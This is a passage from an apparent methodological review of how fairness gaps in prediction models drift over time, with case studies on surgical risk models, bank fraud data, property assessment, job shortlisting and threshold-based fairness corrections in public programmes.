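Small audits were often inconclusive. In one set of 2,000 simulated audits with 1,250 records per period, Ceross and Zhu tested whether updating had changed the true positive rate gap by more than half a point. Using a standard interval led to the right conclusion in 78 audits, the wrong conclusion in 3, and no clear conclusion in the other 1,919. Calculating the interval another way from the same data led to 376 right conclusions but also 43 wrong ones, including 13 that updating had reduced the gap when it had not.

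Noise can make a gap look stable. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 50% in both groups, and each year's test has 500 positives in one group and 2,000 in the other. The true gap is zero, but the measured gap will usually be a little above or below it. Taking absolute values makes these errors positive, so the average measured gap is about 2 points. A developer who saw roughly 2 points every year might take it for a small, persistent disparity. With the signs kept, the developer would see the advantage switch between the groups.

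### Eight months of bank account applications

Surveys change slowly, but people who commit fraud have a reason to change their methods. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues published the Bank Account Fraud data in *Turning the Tables* (2022) so that researchers could test models under such conditions. Each of the six artificial data sets contains a million applications for an online bank account, dated from February to September. Deho and colleagues used data from this collection to compare tests on shuffled data with tests on later data.

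Jesus and colleagues started from a real bank's records, added noise to protect the applicants, and trained a neural network to generate similar records. They included the month as an extra column, then sampled from the network's output so that each month had about the right number of applications and share of fraud. Fraud made up between 0.85% and 1.5% of each month's applications, with higher shares in the later months. They trained on the first six months and tested on the last two, which they describe as common practice in fraud detection.

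A positive prediction here means the bank rejects the application, so a false positive is an honest applicant refused an account. This makes the false positive rate a natural fairness measure. If one age group's rate is 10% and another's is 5%, honest applicants in the first group are twice as likely to be refused.

The false positive rate also has a technical advantage when the fraud rate changes. Under label shift, a fixed model's false positive rate stays the same in each group, but its precision changes. For example, with a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 5%, about 8% of flagged applications are fraudulent when the fraud rate is 0.85%, and about 13% when it is 1.5%.

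In some versions of the data, the bias between groups differs between the training months and the test months, so a shuffled test mixes the two biases. Suppose one input separates honest from fraudulent applications well in group A for the first six months, then stops working. A model that relies on this input for group A wrongly flags 2% of the group's honest applicants at first and 10% later. For group B, it relies on other inputs and wrongly flags 5% throughout. If every month has the same number of honest applicants in each group, three quarters of the shuffled test records come from the months when the input worked.

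| False positive rate | Months 1–6 | Months 7–8 | All eight months, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Group B | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Gap, A minus B | −3 points | +5 points | −1 point |

The shuffled test suggests that group B is at a slight disadvantage, but in the last two months honest applicants in group A are twice as likely to be rejected. This assumes that the shuffled model still relies on the faulty input, which is likely because most of its training records come from before the change. More records from the same eight months would not help, but training on months 1 to 6 and testing on months 7 and 8 would reveal the problem.

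The result depends on what changes between the two periods. If only the groups' fraud rates changed (label shift), a shuffled test of a fixed model would correctly estimate the gap in false positive rates, but not the gap in precision.

These biases are deliberate, so they show how a shuffled test can fail but not how often it fails at real banks. The generator also produces each application separately, so the data can't show what happens when the same person applies in May and again in July. In real records, a random split could put near-copies of that person's application in both the training and test sets.

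### One model for each training year

Ding and colleagues tested one model on different years. A developer could also do the reverse, training a separate model on each past year and testing them all on the same later year. Every model would then be tested on the same people, so differences between the models' results would come from the training data (and from chance in training) rather than from changes in who applied.

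Even if an old model's gap between groups stays steady on later data, a newly trained model could have a different gap. Suppose mortgage lenders tightened their rules after a financial crisis, but their applicants hardly changed. Any single model trained to predict approvals would select about the same share of each group every year, but models trained before and after the crisis would make different predictions for the same person.

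### Why some gaps stay steady

The census data tend to be stable partly because the survey draws a new sample from the same country every year by roughly the same method. A college or a bank has much less control over who is in its data. If a college lowers its fees or a bank advertises to students, the people it scores can change within a year, and probably more in some groups than in others.

Income and employment also depend on millions of separate decisions, so no single employer can change the relation between schooling and income for the whole country. By contrast, a mortgage approval depends on a lender's rules, and whether a student passes depends partly on an examination that one committee can rewrite. When one decision can change the outcome for everyone, the relation between inputs and outcome can shift suddenly, as it might have in the online courses that Deho and colleagues studied.

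A measured gap fluctuates more when the groups are small. Suppose the true positive rate is 60% in both groups every year. With 100 positives per group, the measured gap would typically change by about 10 points from one year to the next by chance. With 10,000 per group, it would change by about 1 point. A small college could therefore see an unstable gap even if its students were as stable a population as the census respondents. That instability would not be enough to show drift, and the census result would not be evidence that the college's own gap is steady.

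Finally, nobody acted on the census models' predictions, so they did not affect anyone's wages. A bank that rejects an application changes the outcome and never learns whether the applicant would have committed fraud. Jesus and colleagues limited this problem by using applications from a period with minimal screening, so nearly all outcomes were known. Once a bank uses the model to reject people, it can no longer count the false positives among them, and the gap between groups measured from the remaining records could stay steady while the true gap grows.

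## Groups followed for years: veterans' surgery and a public employment agency

A hospital can find out what happened to everyone it operated on, unlike a bank that rejects applicants. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on operations from 2013 and measured their fairness gaps in every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The data cover 1,739,666 operations on about a million patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces.

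### Three surgical models from 2013

The models predict whether a patient will die, be readmitted unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of an operation. They are random forests, with inputs based on those of a risk calculator that the American College of Surgeons offers to surgeons and patients. Davis and colleagues left race and ethnicity out of the inputs.

The researchers split the 172,345 operations from 2013 at random, using 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing. This test is a random holdout, similar to one round of shuffled cross-validation within a single year. They then applied the same models to later operations, leaving out the last three months of 2023 to allow time for outcomes to appear.

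Each model flags patients whose predicted risk is above a fixed threshold of 3.8% for death, 8.8% for readmission and 3.7% for pneumonia. These thresholds gave the highest average of sensitivity (the true positive rate) and specificity (one minus the false positive rate) in the whole population. The table shows the accuracy gaps from the 2013 test, with 95% intervals, and what happened afterwards.

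| Accuracy gap | 2013 test, in points | Original model, 2014–2023 | Model with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, women minus men | +12.5 (11.2 to 13.7) | widened | widened less |
| Readmission, women minus men | +9.6 (8.0 to 11.3) | widened | returned to near its 2013 size |
| Pneumonia, women minus men | +9.0 (7.8 to 10.2) | widened | widened about as much |
| Death, Black minus White | +2.0 (0.7 to 3.1) | no drift reported | no drift reported |
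| Readmission, Black minus White | −0.5 (−1.9 to 0.8) | stable | stable |
| Pneumonia, Black minus White | +1.3 (0.3 to 2.3) | widened | widened |

Specificity gaps followed the same pattern, but they are hardly separate evidence. Only about 1% of patients die, so about 99% of the predictions counted in the mortality model's accuracy are for survivors, the only patients specificity counts.

Higher accuracy for women is also a limited advantage, because the models missed a larger share of women's complications. In 2013, sensitivity was 13.8 points lower for women than for men in the readmission model (interval 7.3 to 22.2) and 17.9 points lower in the pneumonia model (1.4 to 34.4). Women had fewer complications than men throughout, so fewer of them probably crossed a threshold chosen for a population that is 91% male. That would reduce false alarms among women but increase missed complications.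 Davis and colleagues note that some gaps are inevitable when groups with different outcome rates share a threshold.

### The gaps after 2013

The accuracy gap by sex widened in all three original models. Overall accuracy fell, and about 90% of the patients are men, so accuracy must have fallen more for men than for women. The random test on 2013 data showed the correct direction of the gap but understated its later size.

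How the gaps between Black and White patients changed depended on the outcome being predicted. The readmission model's overall performance drifted the most of the three, but its racial gaps stayed about the same because performance changed in much the same way in both groups. A hospital that monitored only overall accuracy would have been most concerned about this model, even though its racial gaps had hardly changed.

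The pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for White patients, and Davis and colleagues report that the gap grew. But accuracy had started 1.3 points higher for Black patients. If it was still higher in early 2014, the gap must have closed and then reopened in the other direction, which the paper does not mention. In that case, the 2013 test gave the wrong direction for the gap in later years. A chart of the gap's absolute size would also have shown an improvement followed by a deterioration, even though accuracy for Black patients was falling relative to accuracy for White patients throughout.

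The calibration gap between women and men moved the other way. Davis and colleagues measured calibration with an index that averages the distance between predicted risks and observed complication rates, so lower values are better. In 2013, the pneumonia model's index was 0.6 points overall and 0.4 points higher for women than for men, although the interval for that difference had a lower bound of zero. Over the next ten years, calibration stayed stable for women and worsened for men, so the gap narrowed.

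Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, defined fairness drift as performance drift that differs between groups, and asked whether it could ever justify pausing a tool. The pneumonia model shows why a rule for when to pause would be hard to write. For the same patients over the same years, its accuracy gap by sex grew while its calibration gap by sex shrank, and the smaller calibration gap was no improvement for either sex.

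### Updating the model for everyone at once

Davis and colleagues also ran a second version of each model, which they updated whenever its calibration deteriorated in the population as a whole:

1. They kept a running calibration curve, which compared predicted with observed risks and adjusted as new patients arrived.
2. A drift detector raised an alarm if the calibration error grew, and selected a window of recent operations to learn from.
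3. A statistical test chose among four options, preferring small changes: leave the model alone, shift all its predictions up or down, stretch them as well, or pass them through a flexible curve.

Each of these options converts the forest's old predictions into new ones, in the same way for every patient, without retraining the forest. This process updated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Two of the pneumonia updates and two of the readmission updates came in 2020, when the pandemic disturbed outcome rates.

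Even a simple shift affects who is flagged. The readmission rate fell from 9.3% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023. If nothing else had changed, the right correction would have multiplied each patient's predicted odds of readmission by about 0.77, and a patient would then have needed an original prediction of 11.2%, instead of 8.8%, to cross the threshold. Recalibrating the scores this way is equivalent to raising the threshold for everyone, which means fewer false alarms but more missed readmissions. The readmission model fit this pattern, since updating restored its accuracy and calibration to their original levels or better but left its sensitivity below its original level.

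A single correction can't repair a difference in how well the model ranks patients in each group. If the calibration curve always rises, patients within a group stay in the same order and the group's AUC doesn't change. The correction also depends mainly on men, who had 1,580,989 of the operations, while women had 158,677. Suppose a model overestimates risk by 2 points for men and is exactly right for women, and men are 90% of patients. The average error is 1.8 points, so the update lowers every prediction by that amount. The error for men falls to 0.2 points, but the model now underestimates women's risk by 1.8 points.

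Updating the surgical models brought the accuracy gap by sex back to about its original size for readmission and slowed its growth for death. For pneumonia, the paper's results section reports no effect on this gap (*P* = .73 to .75), but its discussion says updating eased some of the drift. The *P* values are more consistent with the results section. Updating also improved the pneumonia model's accuracy for both Black and White patients, but the gap that had opened between them remained.

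Calibration by sex is the clearest case of updating widening a gap. Updates to the pneumonia model improved calibration for both sexes, but more for men, so in later years the updated model had a larger gap than the original. A hospital that judged the two versions by this gap alone would have kept the original. In the census data, by contrast, Ceross and Zhu found that scheduled updating narrowed the average gap in false positive rates between Black and White people but raised the rate for Black people by about 0.6 points. Both examples are reasons to report each group's rates next to the gap.

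Retraining is the more thorough alternative, and its effect depends on which records are used. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) compared four strategies for models that predict weeks of severe high blood sugar in young people with type 1 diabetes. They divided each of four data sets into six batches by date, with each patient in only one batch. The table shows the average absolute equal opportunity gap, in percentage points.

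| Groups by | Never retrained | Latest batch only | Random sample of past batches | All past batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 21 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Age | 16 | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| Caregiver's education | 25 | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| Caregiver's income | 19 | 19 | 17 | 17 |

Retraining on all past data gave a smaller gap than never retraining in all four comparisons. Bilionis and colleagues write that using only the latest batch consistently made disparities worse, but the results in their table are mixed, and that strategy gave the smallest gap by sex of the four strategies. The random sample had about as many records as an average batch but had a higher AUC (0.64 to 0.65, against 0.60 to 0.61), perhaps because its records came from more patients. The data covered only 496 patients, or about 20 per batch, so chance could explain much of the difference between these gaps.

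### What changes in the patients can explain

Women's share of the veterans' operations rose from 7.6% in 2013 to 11.5% in 2023. This demographic shift can't explain why the gap widened. Because the models were more accurate for women, the 3.9-point rise would have added 0.4 to 0.5 points to overall accuracy at the 2013 gaps, but overall accuracy fell. The women who had surgery in 2023 may also have differed from those in 2013 in age or in the operations they needed. That could have changed the gap, but the rise in women's share doesn't show whether there were such differences.

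The fall in readmissions explains more, but mainly about precision. Asiaee and Aryan proved that under pure label shift, each group's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, and so do the gaps between groups in these measures. With the readmission model's 2013 sensitivity of 69.4% and specificity of 67.8%, a drop in the readmission rate from 9.3% to 7.3% would lower precision from 18.1% to about 14.5% but change accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

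An algorithm that the same health system uses in practice followed almost this pattern. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a score that ranks more than 5 million veterans a year by their risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. Between 2016 and 2020, the share of veterans with this outcome fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, and precision among the tenth with the highest scores fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Accuracy barely changed. Recalibration could not have improved that precision, because rescaling the scores leaves the same people in the highest tenth. Kolla and colleagues did not report results by group.

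The readmission rate fell, but that can't explain all the changes in the surgical readmission model's performance. Its sensitivity rose over the years while its accuracy fell, so its specificity must have fallen too. The model was therefore flagging a larger share of both the patients who were readmitted and those who weren't. One likely reason is that the records showed more illness, which raised patients' predicted risk. The share of patients with heart failure rose from 9.9% in 2013 to 12.3% in the later years combined, the share with complicated hypertension from 5.9% to 10.5%, and the share with renal failure from 11.5% to 14.6%.

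*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) recounts a similar case from heart surgery in Great Britain and Ireland. Between 2001 and 2011, the average risk of death in hospital predicted by the EuroSCORE model rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Better care of sicker patients could produce this, and so could more thorough record-keeping. If either change was greater for men than for women, it would widen the accuracy gap by sex. Davis and colleagues describe the patients' illnesses only for the whole cohort, not by sex, so this explanation remains a guess.

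### How firm the surgical trends are

Davis and colleagues applied the models to old records, so, as with the census models, nobody acted on the predictions. A surgeon who sees a high predicted risk might postpone the operation or watch the patient more closely. Either response could change the gap in ways this study can't measure.

They also tested many trends without correcting for their number. Nine metrics, three outcomes and two pairs of groups make 54 gaps, or 108 counting both versions of the models. At the threshold they used, *P* < .01, about one of 108 trends would appear significant by chance. The widening by sex appeared in all three models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The single widening by race is more likely to be, although it too met the threshold. Neighbouring quarters may also resemble each other, which would make a straight-line trend look more certain than it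 is. A straight line can also miss a gap that opens for two years and closes again.

Some groups in this huge cohort are small. Davis and colleagues compared only Black and White patients by race, because there were too few others to follow by quarter (1,776 of the 2013 operations were on Asian or Pacific Islander patients and 1,171 on Native Americans or Alaska Natives). Even women had only about 2,600 operations in the 2013 test set, and probably fewer than 30 deaths. The interval for the mortality model's sensitivity gap between the sexes runs from −22.5 to +21.5 points, too wide to tell which sex the model served better.

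### Frozen property values in Cook County

In the surgical study, both the patients and their outcomes changed. The cause of drift is easier to see in property tax assessment, a system in real use, because assessed values stay fixed for years while sale prices move. *Fairness Drift* (Meng Liu, 2026) followed assessments in Cook County, Illinois. A fair system would assess cheap and expensive homes at the same fraction of their sale price, but the county had long over-assessed the cheap ones.

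Suppose the assessor values a cheap home at $100,000 and an expensive one at $400,000, and they sell for $80,000 and $400,000. The ratios of assessed value to price are 1.25 and 1.00. If the cheap home's price then rises to $120,000 and the expensive one's to $500,000, the ratios become 0.83 and 0.80. Most of the unfairness disappears even though the assessments stay the same.

This happened on a smaller scale in the county's southern suburbs, where prices rose much faster in cheap neighbourhoods than in expensive ones. In 2017, a home twice as expensive as another had an assessment ratio about 27% lower. The difference shrank to about 23% while the 2017 values were still in force. A new machine-learning system was introduced there in 2023 but brought no further improvement. Prices had just stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest, so the new values there were too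 high. In Chicago in 2021, the same system had removed about half of the bias against cheap homes. Someone studying only one of these places would have credited or blamed the algorithm for changes partly caused by the housing market.

### Shortlisting at Barcelona's employment agency

A gap can also shrink because everyone's chances have fallen. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment agency, using about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022. An analyst at the agency searches for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue, reviews the profiles it returns and sends a shortlist to the employer. The shortlisting rate therefore reflects the platform's hidden ranking, the analyst's judgment and the pool of candidates, and the audit could not separate their effects.

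Men's shortlisting rate was about 6.5 percentage points higher than women's in 2017 and less than 1.3 points higher in 2022. Over the same period, the overall rate fell from about 18% to about 9%. Low rates limit how large a gap in points can be. For example, if the agency shortlisted 1% of men and no women, the gap would be only 1 point.

Dividing the women's rate by the men's avoids this problem. If the overall rate lay about midway between the two sexes' rates, the audit's figures imply roughly the following:

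| | 2017 | 2022 | 2022, had the ratio stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men shortlisted | 21.3% | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| Women shortlisted | 14.8% | 8.4% | 7.4% |
| Gap, men minus women | +6.5 points | +1.3 points | +3.2 points |
| Women's rate divided by men's | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

Falling rates alone would have halved the gap to 3.2 points. The rest of the decrease came from a rise in the ratio of women's chances to men's. That ratio rose above 0.80. US regulators treat a ratio below that level as a sign of adverse impact, but Spanish law has no equivalent benchmark. A woman's chance of being shortlisted still fell by more than 6 points, and the gap narrowed because a man's fell by almost 12.

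Even a better ratio doesn't show that the agency treated women more fairly, because the mix of vacancies may have changed. Over the whole period, analysts shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men for full-time jobs, but 12.1% of women and 11.7% of men for part-time jobs. If part-time jobs made up 20% of each sex's pairings, the overall gap would be 2.2 points and the ratio 0.81. If the part-time share rose to 60%, the gap would fall to 0.9 points and the ratio would rise to 0.92, even though women would be no more likely than before to be shortlisted for either kind of job. Galdón-Clavell does not break down the yearly gaps by type of job, and says that aggregated data cannot show whether the convergence was a real improvement. She thinks a plausible reason for the lower rates is that applications grew faster than vacancies.

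The two end points are not quite comparable either, because the 2017 figure covers only September to December and the 2022 figure only January to September. Any seasonal pattern in hiring could affect the difference. About 24% of the records don't list a gender, and the gap would also change if the mix of people who left it out shifted over time.

The audit had no data on candidates' qualifications and almost none on what employers did with the shortlists, so it could measure demographic parity but not equal opportunity, which requires knowing which candidates were suitable. If the women in the 2022 pool were better qualified than the men, that year's 1.3-point gap in men's favour could be less fair than the 6.5-point gap in 2017.

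## Fairness corrections chosen on past data and tested on the next cohort

An agency that finds a gap like Barcelona Activa's can try to correct it, for instance by selecting more people from the group it has been passing over. It has to choose the correction using past records, where it knows the outcomes, and then apply it to people whose outcomes it doesn't know yet. The correction may close the gap in the old records but not in the next cohort. A temporal holdout can test this the same way it tests a model.

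### Separate thresholds for a fixed number of places

The correction with the best record in such tests gives each group its own threshold. Suppose a college can tutor 100 students a year and wants to reach those who would otherwise fail. Here, a positive prediction means an offer of tutoring, and the true positive rate, often called recall, is the share of failing students who get an offer. The college first ranks last year's students, whom nobody tutored, by predicted risk.

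| | Places | Failing students reached | All failing students | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one shared threshold | 80 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| B, one shared threshold | 20 | 15 | 50 | 30% |
| A, separate thresholds | 66 | 42 | 100 | 42% |
| B, separate thresholds | 34 | 21 | 50 | 42% |

The college then lowers the threshold for group B and raises it for group A, swapping one student at a time to keep the total at 100. This can only raise recall in B and lower it in A, so the two meet at a single point (apart from ties), here 42%. The ratio of recall in A to recall in B falls from 1.67 to 1. Precision drops from 65% to 63%, because 8 of the 14 students who lose a place would have failed, compared with 6 of the 14 who gain one.

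For next year, the college could freeze either the two thresholds or the number of places for each group, 66 for A and 34 for B. If scores are higher in both groups next year, the old thresholds might select 130 students for 100 places. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, therefore froze the numbers. The college would then give places to the 66 highest-scoring students in A and the 34 highest-scoring in B, whatever their scores.

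### Four public programmes

They tested the correction on four problems, three of which came from projects with government agencies.

| Programme | Outcome predicted | Places | Groups | Test cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | jail booking within a year | 500 | race | 10 |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | violation within a year | 500 | neighbourhood income | 9 |
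| School support, El Salvador | student doesn't return next year | 10,000 | over-age for grade or not | 5 |
| Classroom crowdfunding, DonorsChoose | project not fully funded in four months | 1,000 | school poverty | 10 |

Each test used three successive cohorts:

1. They trained many models on the earliest cohort.
2. They applied these to the second cohort, chose a model that did well there, and found the numbers of places that equalized recall.
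3. They retrained the model with the second cohort included, applied it to the third cohort with the numbers frozen, and measured recall and precision.

The researchers left time between cohorts for outcomes to appear, then moved all three cohorts forward and repeated the test. Retraining can change the scale of the scores, which is another reason to fix the number selected instead of the score threshold.

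Without a correction, every programme had a large disparity on the unseen cohort. In Johnson County, recall was about 50% higher for white people than for others. In El Salvador, the disparity reached 250%, though that figure is uncertain because there were only five test cohorts and one had little disparity.

The correction removed most of the disparity in recall. Rodolfa and colleagues compared the Johnson County models cohort by cohort and found that the uncorrected models had 40% to 100% higher recall for white people than for Black people, while the corrected models had a recall ratio near 1. The ratio between white and Hispanic people also improved, but it varied much more from one cohort to the next, probably because only about 11% of each cohort was Hispanic. They also changed the number of places, which moves every threshold, and both ratios improved at every number they tried.

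Precision changed by less than 1 percentage point in all four programmes, or fewer than five people on a list of 500. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest this is because the programmes can help so few people. Many people in each group are at serious risk just above and just below a high threshold, so swapping some of them reduces precision only slightly. The researchers expect a larger loss of precision where a programme can help a larger share of people, or where the model is much less accurate for one group.

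Some of the later cohorts overlapped with earlier ones. Johnson County's cohorts consist of residents with a history of mental health needs who left jail in the previous three years, so the same person can appear in several. San Jose has the same 4,500 or so properties to inspect every year. A correction should carry over more easily when consecutive cohorts overlap this much, but the correction also worked on the crowdfunding projects, where each cohort was new.

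### Other corrections under the same test

In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) ran temporal tests of other corrections on the same four problems.

| Correction | Recall disparity on later cohorts |
|---|---|
| Leave the group out of the inputs | somewhat smaller in two programmes, unchanged in San Jose, slightly larger in Johnson County |
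| Resample the training data | often smaller for crowdfunding and El Salvador, never removed in the other two |
| Add a fairness constraint during training | slightly smaller in three, clearly larger in El Salvador |
| Pick a fairer model from those already trained | removed for crowdfunding at the cost of nearly half the precision, unchanged in San Jose |
| Separate thresholds | removed in most cases, with little loss of precision |
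| A separate model for each group, plus separate thresholds | reduced in all four, but one version overshot in San Jose |

Only the two corrections with separate thresholds worked consistently. The Bristol study's mitigation methods, which rarely narrowed a gap, were all forms of resampling or reweighting.

The constraint failed because it equalized recall at the model's usual threshold of about 0.5, but the programmes could help only the highest-scoring people. This problem has little to do with time. Suppose four people in group A who need help have scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four in group B have 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5, recall is 75% in both groups. At 0.8, it is 50% in A and zero in B. Lamba and colleagues say that the method might do well in programmes without a fixed number of places.

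The cause of the other failures is less clear. Testing only on later cohorts can't show whether resampling stopped working as the population changed or would have failed just as badly on other people from the training period.

### Rental assistance in Allegheny County

Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024) tested a model on past cohorts and then on live data in *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*. Among tenants facing eviction in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the model selects the 100 most likely to use homelessness services in the next 12 months. The researchers corrected for fairness by choosing among models instead of setting separate thresholds. They compared over 5,000 versions on 18 temporal splits and, for the live run, used the best performer that met their fairness goals. Baumann (2025), one of the researchers, reprinted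 the study in a doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*.

| | Random forest, past splits | Logistic regression, past splits | Live run, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision among the 100 | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Recall ratio, Black to white | 1.34 | 1.14 | not reported |
| Recall ratio, women to men | 0.90 | 0.87 | not reported |

Vajiac and colleagues wanted higher recall for Black tenants, who made up 60% of those who became homeless in these cohorts, although only 14% of the county's residents are Black. They reported that the models slightly under-served women, and left that problem unsolved. Recall differed much more by whether people had been homeless before. The random forest found 55% of those who had, but only 4% of those who became homeless for the first time.

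For the live run, the researchers made a list of 100 people in September 2022, left the county's usual process unchanged, and waited a year. Twenty-two of the 100 used homelessness services. This rate closely matched the results on the past splits, which is good evidence that neither temporal leakage nor picking the best of so many versions had inflated the backtest's precision. Leakage was a real risk because an early version had relied on whether a tenant's age was missing from the records, and the county filled in ages when people later came for help.

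The live run doesn't show whether the recall ratios carried over, because Vajiac and colleagues reported no live results by group. Such results would have been very imprecise anyway. If 75 tenants became homeless, as in a typical cohort, and 60% of them were Black, a recall ratio of 1.34 based on 22 people would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 2.9.

### Twenty-one corrected models and a simulated shift

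Separate thresholds did less well in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026). Narla tested ThresholdOptimizer, from the open-source library Fairlearn, in eight evaluations covering areas such as criminal justice, lending, health and education. Each evaluation used two or three models, giving 21 pairs of model and domain. The aim was demographic parity, so the gap here is the difference between the highest and lowest group selection rates. Narla set the limit for an acceptable gap at 0.1.

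ThresholdOptimizer did not have to keep the number of people selected constant. In consumer lending, one model had predicted default for under 4% of borrowers. The correction raised this to about 40% in every income group, twice the actual rate. The groups were then nearly equal, but a lender using these predictions would have turned away far more people in every group. Rodolfa and colleagues ruled this out by fixing the number of places.

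Narla also ran a monitor on each corrected model:

| First alarm | Pairs | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| Within two steps of deployment | 9 | criminal justice (3), census income (3), education (2), health (1) |
| Seven or eight steps into the shift | 5 | law school, evaluated twice |
| Never | 7 | consumer lending (2), agricultural lending (2), health (2), education (1) |

Narla simulated the shift by moving each gap in a straight line from its corrected value 60% of the way back to its original value. The monitor added any excess over 0.11 to a running total and raised an alarm once the total passed 0.1. For one law school model, the correction had cut the gap from 0.351 to 0.030, so the shift raised it to 0.030 + 0.6 × 0.321 = 0.22. If this took ten steps, the gap would pass 0.11 at the fifth step and the alarm would come at the seventh. If Narla had chosen 20% instead, the gap would have stopped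 at 0.094, below the 0.11 threshold, and there would have been no alarm.

The five late alarms therefore don't show how long a correction lasts, and they all come from one data set. Six of the seven pairs without an alarm had gaps below 0.1 both before and after the correction, so moving between those two gaps could never set off the monitor. In agricultural lending, the correction had widened the gap, so the simulated shift narrowed it. Narla acknowledges that the groups of alarms describe how the monitor behaves, not which domains are more fragile.

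The nine early alarms are more informative because they don't depend on the shift. The corrections behind them had never brought the gap under 0.1 on the test records. Narla traced part of the problem to tiny groups. The criminal justice test set contained one Native American defendant and seven Asian defendants, and such groups had the highest or lowest selection rate. With groups of fewer than 30 people excluded, the correction narrowed the gap in all six criminal justice and census models, but brought it below 0.1 in only one.

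Narla had also chosen the thresholds on the same records used to train the models. A random forest can fit those records almost perfectly, so its scores on them are a poor guide to its scores for new people. For the education data, thresholds chosen this way widened the random forest's gap from 0.235 to 0.363. When Narla chose them on records held out of training, the gap fell to 0.007. The health random forest's gap also fell below 0.1. Neither check would bring the remaining six of the nine under the limit.

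### Why a correction fails later

If the gap remains in the next cohort, the correction may never have worked on unseen data, it may have been fitted to noise, or the groups may have changed. An agency can distinguish these explanations by measuring the gap on records from the original period that it did not use to choose the correction, and by repeating the choice on several different samples. The numbers below are invented and show the gap in recall (A minus B) in percentage points.

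| Reason for failure | Records used to choose the correction | Other records, same period | Next cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never worked on unseen data | 0 | about +15 every time | about +15 |
| Fitted to noise | 0 | anywhere from −15 to +15 | anywhere from −15 to +15 |
| Groups changed | 0 | about 0 | about +15 |

The fairness corrections to Narla's random forests in education and health never worked on unseen data. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) warns that a model which meets a fairness constraint on its training data will probably violate it slightly on new data, even from the same distribution, and proposes enforcing the constraint on a separate validation set. This helps, but in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021), neural networks remained unfair on the test set even after the researchers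 had used a holdout set to optimize fairness. Shuffled cross-validation can detect such failures without any later data, provided the developer chooses the correction anew in each round without using the test fold.

Noise matters most when a group is small. Suppose 30 people in group B needed help last year, and the chosen threshold reached 12 of them, or 40%. The threshold's true recall could easily be 31% or 49%. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) finds the same pattern in neural networks trained on the COMPAS data, where the gap between training and test fairness is most noticeable when there are few training records.

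Choosing a separate model for each group makes the noise worse, because when many models are compared on a small group, the best one often scores highest by chance. If that model appears to have a precision of 60%, the programme needs 20 places to reach 12 of 30 people in need, a recall of 40%. If its precision is only 40% in the next cohort, those 20 places reach 8 of 30, and recall is 27%. Rodolfa and colleagues tested this approach in Johnson County by taking whichever model had the highest precision for each group in the second cohort. It was less effective for the small Hispanic group, but it caught up when the researchers resampled the data so that Hispanic people made up more than 20%. Separately trained models overshot in San Jose, which had by far the smallest data set of the four programmes.

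Of these causes, only a change in the groups requires a later cohort to detect. Even with one, noise can be mistaken for change, as it may have been in the small university courses that Deho and colleagues studied.

The effect of a later change depends on what the agency froze. Suppose that 100 students in group B would fail next year instead of 50, and nothing changes in group A. If the college has frozen the number of places for each group, its 34 places for group B can reach at most 34% of the students there who would fail, while recall in group A stays at 42%. Recall then differs by at least 8 points between the groups, even though the college is following the correction exactly.

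Frozen thresholds would avoid this under pure label shift, since recall would still be 42% in both groups by Asiaee and Aryan's result. But the college would need more places. If group B has 500 students, about 54 of them would now be above the threshold. Together with the 66 from group A, that makes 120 students for 100 places.

The college can avoid this by raising both thresholds together. Under label shift, the pairs of thresholds that give equal recall on last year's records still do so for the new students, so the college can choose the pair that selects exactly 100 of them without waiting to see who fails. This only works if the college keeps the same model, because retraining changes the scores. If the groups have changed in some other way, for example because a new examination is harder for group B, the old pairs may no longer give equal recall, and the college won't know until the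 results are in.

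## How to build a later-period fairness test

A test on people from a later period can still give the wrong gap between groups if the delay between training and testing differs from the delay in real use, or if the records leave out some of the people or outcomes from the test period.

### Cutoff and horizon

Suppose the college trains a model once and uses it on the next three intakes, which are equal in size. The equal opportunity gap (A minus B) is +5 points in the first year, +9 in the second and +13 in the third. A test on only the first year after the cutoff would give +5 points, understating the three-year average of +9. If the college instead retrained every year, it would use each model for only one year, and a test three years ahead would overstate the gap.

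How much the delay matters depends on how fast the data change. In Hendel's (2026) *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, a classifier had to tell which of two records from the same hard drive came first. It did little better than chance when the records were a month apart (AUC 0.525), but much better when they were three to six months apart (0.734). Hendel advises making the gap between training and test data as long as the gap between training and use.

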